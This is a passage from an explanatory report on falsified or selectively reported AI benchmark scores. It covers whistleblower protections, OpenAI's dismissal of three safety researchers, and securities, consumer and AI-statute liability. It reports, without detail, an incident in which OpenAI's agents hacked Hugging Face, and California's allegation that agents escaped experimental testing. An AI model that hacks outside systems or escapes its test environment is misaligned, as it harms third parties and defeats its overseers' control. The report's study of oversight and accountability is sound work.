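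When OpenAI changed its GPT-6 Astra figures without a notice like this, outsiders had to compare archived copies of the page and guess the reasons. The company should also correct any comparison tables, translations, sales material and investor presentations that contain the old number, and write to customers whose contracts mention it.

### People who report from inside

Sometimes only a colleague knows about the other eight runs. Whether the law protects that person depends largely on what the test measured.

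California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or another such employee with the power to investigate. A tester who finds that someone lowered a bioweapons score would probably qualify for protection, but one who finds a best-of-nine coding score probably would not.

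Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any report they make. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed whom the law covers. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report breaches of SB 53.

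*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that general whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but not those who report dangers that are still legal. This limitation affects people who raise concerns about test results, because a selectively reported score can mislead readers without clearly breaking a law.

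The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track a bill to create one in late September, and that it was still pending in November. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to certain dangers. Existing securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include a false score in material for investors.

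The European Union's AI Office has run an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected AI Act breaches since November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches since August 2026. As with SB 53, a report about an ordinary coding score may fall outside the Act.

#### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The dispute, which isn't about altered scores, shows how hard it can be to judge a dismissal from outside.

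KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, which examined the incident. He said the company told him only that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

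OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It said that all three of the safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had confirmed the mishandling of sensitive information. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations on openness and outside evaluation.

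*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates, cites the dismissals as evidence that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. It also includes Wang's statement that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, so the public evidence can't settle who is right. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company gave him less than the written notice of the specific allegation and the chance to respond that the federal research rules would require.

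An employee who wants to report a suspicious score should use an official channel, keep a dated note of what they saw, and get legal advice before copying confidential files. The test run's number and date may be enough for an investigator to find the evidence, and sharing them gives the company less reason to complain about leaked secrets than sharing files would.

### Legal liability for false test results

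#### Securities law

A company that gives investors a materially false test result may be liable for fraud. The closest case to a fabricated score involves an alleged scam. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Cryptoaiml, which had advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy. The SEC alleges that the company had no genuine trading platform and made no trades. The case is pending.

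Companies with real products face claims too. Investors sued Tempus AI, a medical technology company, in June 2025, alleging that it had overstated its AI capabilities, among other things, according to the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026). Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) describes how two investment advisers agreed in March 2024 to pay a combined $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. None of these cases involved a developer's benchmark score. If one did, a court would have to decide whether the difference in the score mattered to investors. A three-point difference might not matter on an obscure test, but it could on one that a company uses to claim the lead over a rival.

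#### Consumer protection

Regulators have challenged published accuracy figures under consumer law. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the very low hallucination rates it advertised for its medical software. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure. Neither regulator had to identify an employee who had altered a test.

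California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns how the company ran its tests. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled experimental testing, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

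#### AI statutes

SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that knowingly published a lowered score on a bioweapons test could break this rule, but an inflated coding score would normally fall under securities or consumer law.

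The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company that sends the AI Office an altered score in such a response therefore risks a fine even if it never publishes the score.
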